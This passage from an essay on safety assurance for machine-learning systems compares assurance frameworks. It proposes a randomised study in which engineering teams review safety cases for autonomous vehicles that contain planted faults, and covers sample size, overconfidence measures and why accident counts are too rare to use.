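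| Leaves each profession its methods | Not tested; adds only a few questions | Partly; follows the usual ML stages but adds much documentation | Not tested | Not tested; interviewees expected slow adoption |
| More faults found or better decisions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Some evidence of a wider range of hazards; not tested with mixed ML teams |

AMLAS has the most evidence, mainly because more teams have used it and published the results. That doesn't mean it would do best in a fair comparison. The three-part model is much smaller, so it might help more per hour of training, but nobody has measured that either. A trial could also test a combination, since a project could use several of these frameworks together.

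### A study that a few companies could run

Researchers could make the missing comparison without building a system twice. They could recruit teams of three, each with a safety engineer, an ML developer and a system engineer, and ask them to review a safety case that contains deliberate faults. Graydon and Holloway mention a similar method for studying code inspections, in which researchers count how many planted defects people find.

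Each team would spend a day on the study. In the morning, every team reviews the same safety case, such as one for a warehouse vehicle, with twelve planted faults. The researchers then randomly assign the teams to two groups. For the next 90 minutes, one group learns the shared model while the other discusses how to review safety cases, because talking to each other might help by itself, as it did at the semiconductor company. In the afternoon, all teams review a second case, for a different vehicle, with twelve new faults. Both groups get the case in the same notation.

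Most of the planted faults should concern hazards, requirements and assumptions instead of code. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute failures of modern aircraft to the validation of requirements, the check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. They attribute no accidents to the later step of verifying that the system meets those requirements. In an earlier analysis of more than 370 accident and incident reports, Gleirscher and colleagues found that human and specification errors were root causes more often than programming errors.

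Some faults should be visible to one profession alone, such as a mistake in the braking calculation. Others should require knowledge from at least two:

- The labelling rule leaves out people who are half hidden, although the hazard analysis includes them.
- The safety argument treats twelve images of one scene as independent, but the test data show that misses come in runs.
- The stopping distance assumes a processing delay that a new camera has made out of date.

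People who do not know the shared model should write the faults, or the study may only show that the model reveals the problems it was designed around. They could start from Greenwell and colleagues' list of 33 fallacies, which includes using unrepresentative samples and inferring that a system is safe because its parts are, without considering how they interact. In the European aircraft case, four statements supported a claim that the training design for flight crews was valid, but three of them stated only that somebody had specified aspects of the training. A similar fault in an ML case might be citing a written data requirement as proof that the data are sufficient.

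Markers who don't know which group a team was in would count the faults found and the false alarms, and record the time taken. They should count a repeated mistake once, to avoid the recording problem in Greenwell and colleagues' review. They would also need to judge any genuine faults that the researchers had not planted.

The study would measure false confidence by having each participant privately estimate how likely each claim in the case is to have adequate support. If someone's estimates average 90 per cent over 20 claims and only 12 claims (60 per cent) are adequately supported, that person is overconfident by 30 percentage points. This matters because critics of safety cases worry that they encourage confirmation bias, where people look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. A shared model could make this worse by leading all three people to overlook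 the same problems. A team that found one more fault but became much surer that the rest of the argument was sound might make a worse decision about releasing the vehicle.

The number of teams needed depends on how much their scores vary, which a pilot would have to measure. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of two faults, and each team's morning and afternoon scores have a correlation of 0.6. About 18 teams in each group would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 1.5 faults. That means 108 people for one day, or roughly half a working year for one person. Students would be easier to recruit but may not behave like professionals. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies could let employees volunteer for experiments, much as they let employees review technical papers.

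If the shared model works by improving coordination, it should mainly help teams find faults that require knowledge from two professions. If they also find many more mistakes in braking calculations, which one profession can check alone, the training has probably just made them more careful. Comparing the two kinds of fault would follow the advice of Habli and colleagues, who want researchers to compare rival explanations of how a method works, not only ask whether it has an effect.

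### Are accidents too rare and projects too different?

Although the purpose of assurance is to prevent accidents, the study would not count them, because they are too rare to show reliably whether a shared model had helped. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each run for 4,000 hours a year and average one serious accident per ten million hours. Over five years, the fleet would be expected to have two accidents, or one if a shared model halved the rate. But if accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, a fleet with no improvement would still have at most one accident about 41 per cent of the time.

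Instead, one can test the steps that are supposed to lead to fewer accidents. A shared model should make people in different professions ask each other more questions, these questions should uncover more faults, and correcting the faults should remove some hazardous behaviour. The study tests whether using the model helps people find faults. It does not test whether those faults matter, which engineers could partly check by leaving each one in a simulated vehicle and counting the collisions. This evidence is indirect, but if the model does not help people find faults, there is little reason to expect it to prevent accidents.

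Differences between projects are a more serious problem than differences between teams or systems, which researchers can handle by assigning teams at random and giving every team the same cases. A result from warehouse vehicles may not apply to a hospital, and a result from reviewing a finished safety case for a day may not apply to developing a system for three years. Habli and colleagues expect a method's effect to depend on the system. They hypothesize, for example, that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but would reduce safety incidents for an autonomous taxiing system. Researchers could test a version of this by repeating the one-day study with a conventional system.

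Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would approve duplicating the assurance work on a real project, and think it more practical to observe real projects than to experiment on them. Researchers could follow a few teams for a year before and a year after they adopt a shared model. Each time someone changed a camera, a data set or the operating conditions, the researchers would record whether the people who needed to know found out before the next release. Other things would also change over the two years, so the comparison would be weaker than a randomised one. But changes to cameras, data sets and operating conditions happen far more often than accidents. The records would also show whether people still consulted the model after the researchers stopped reminding them.
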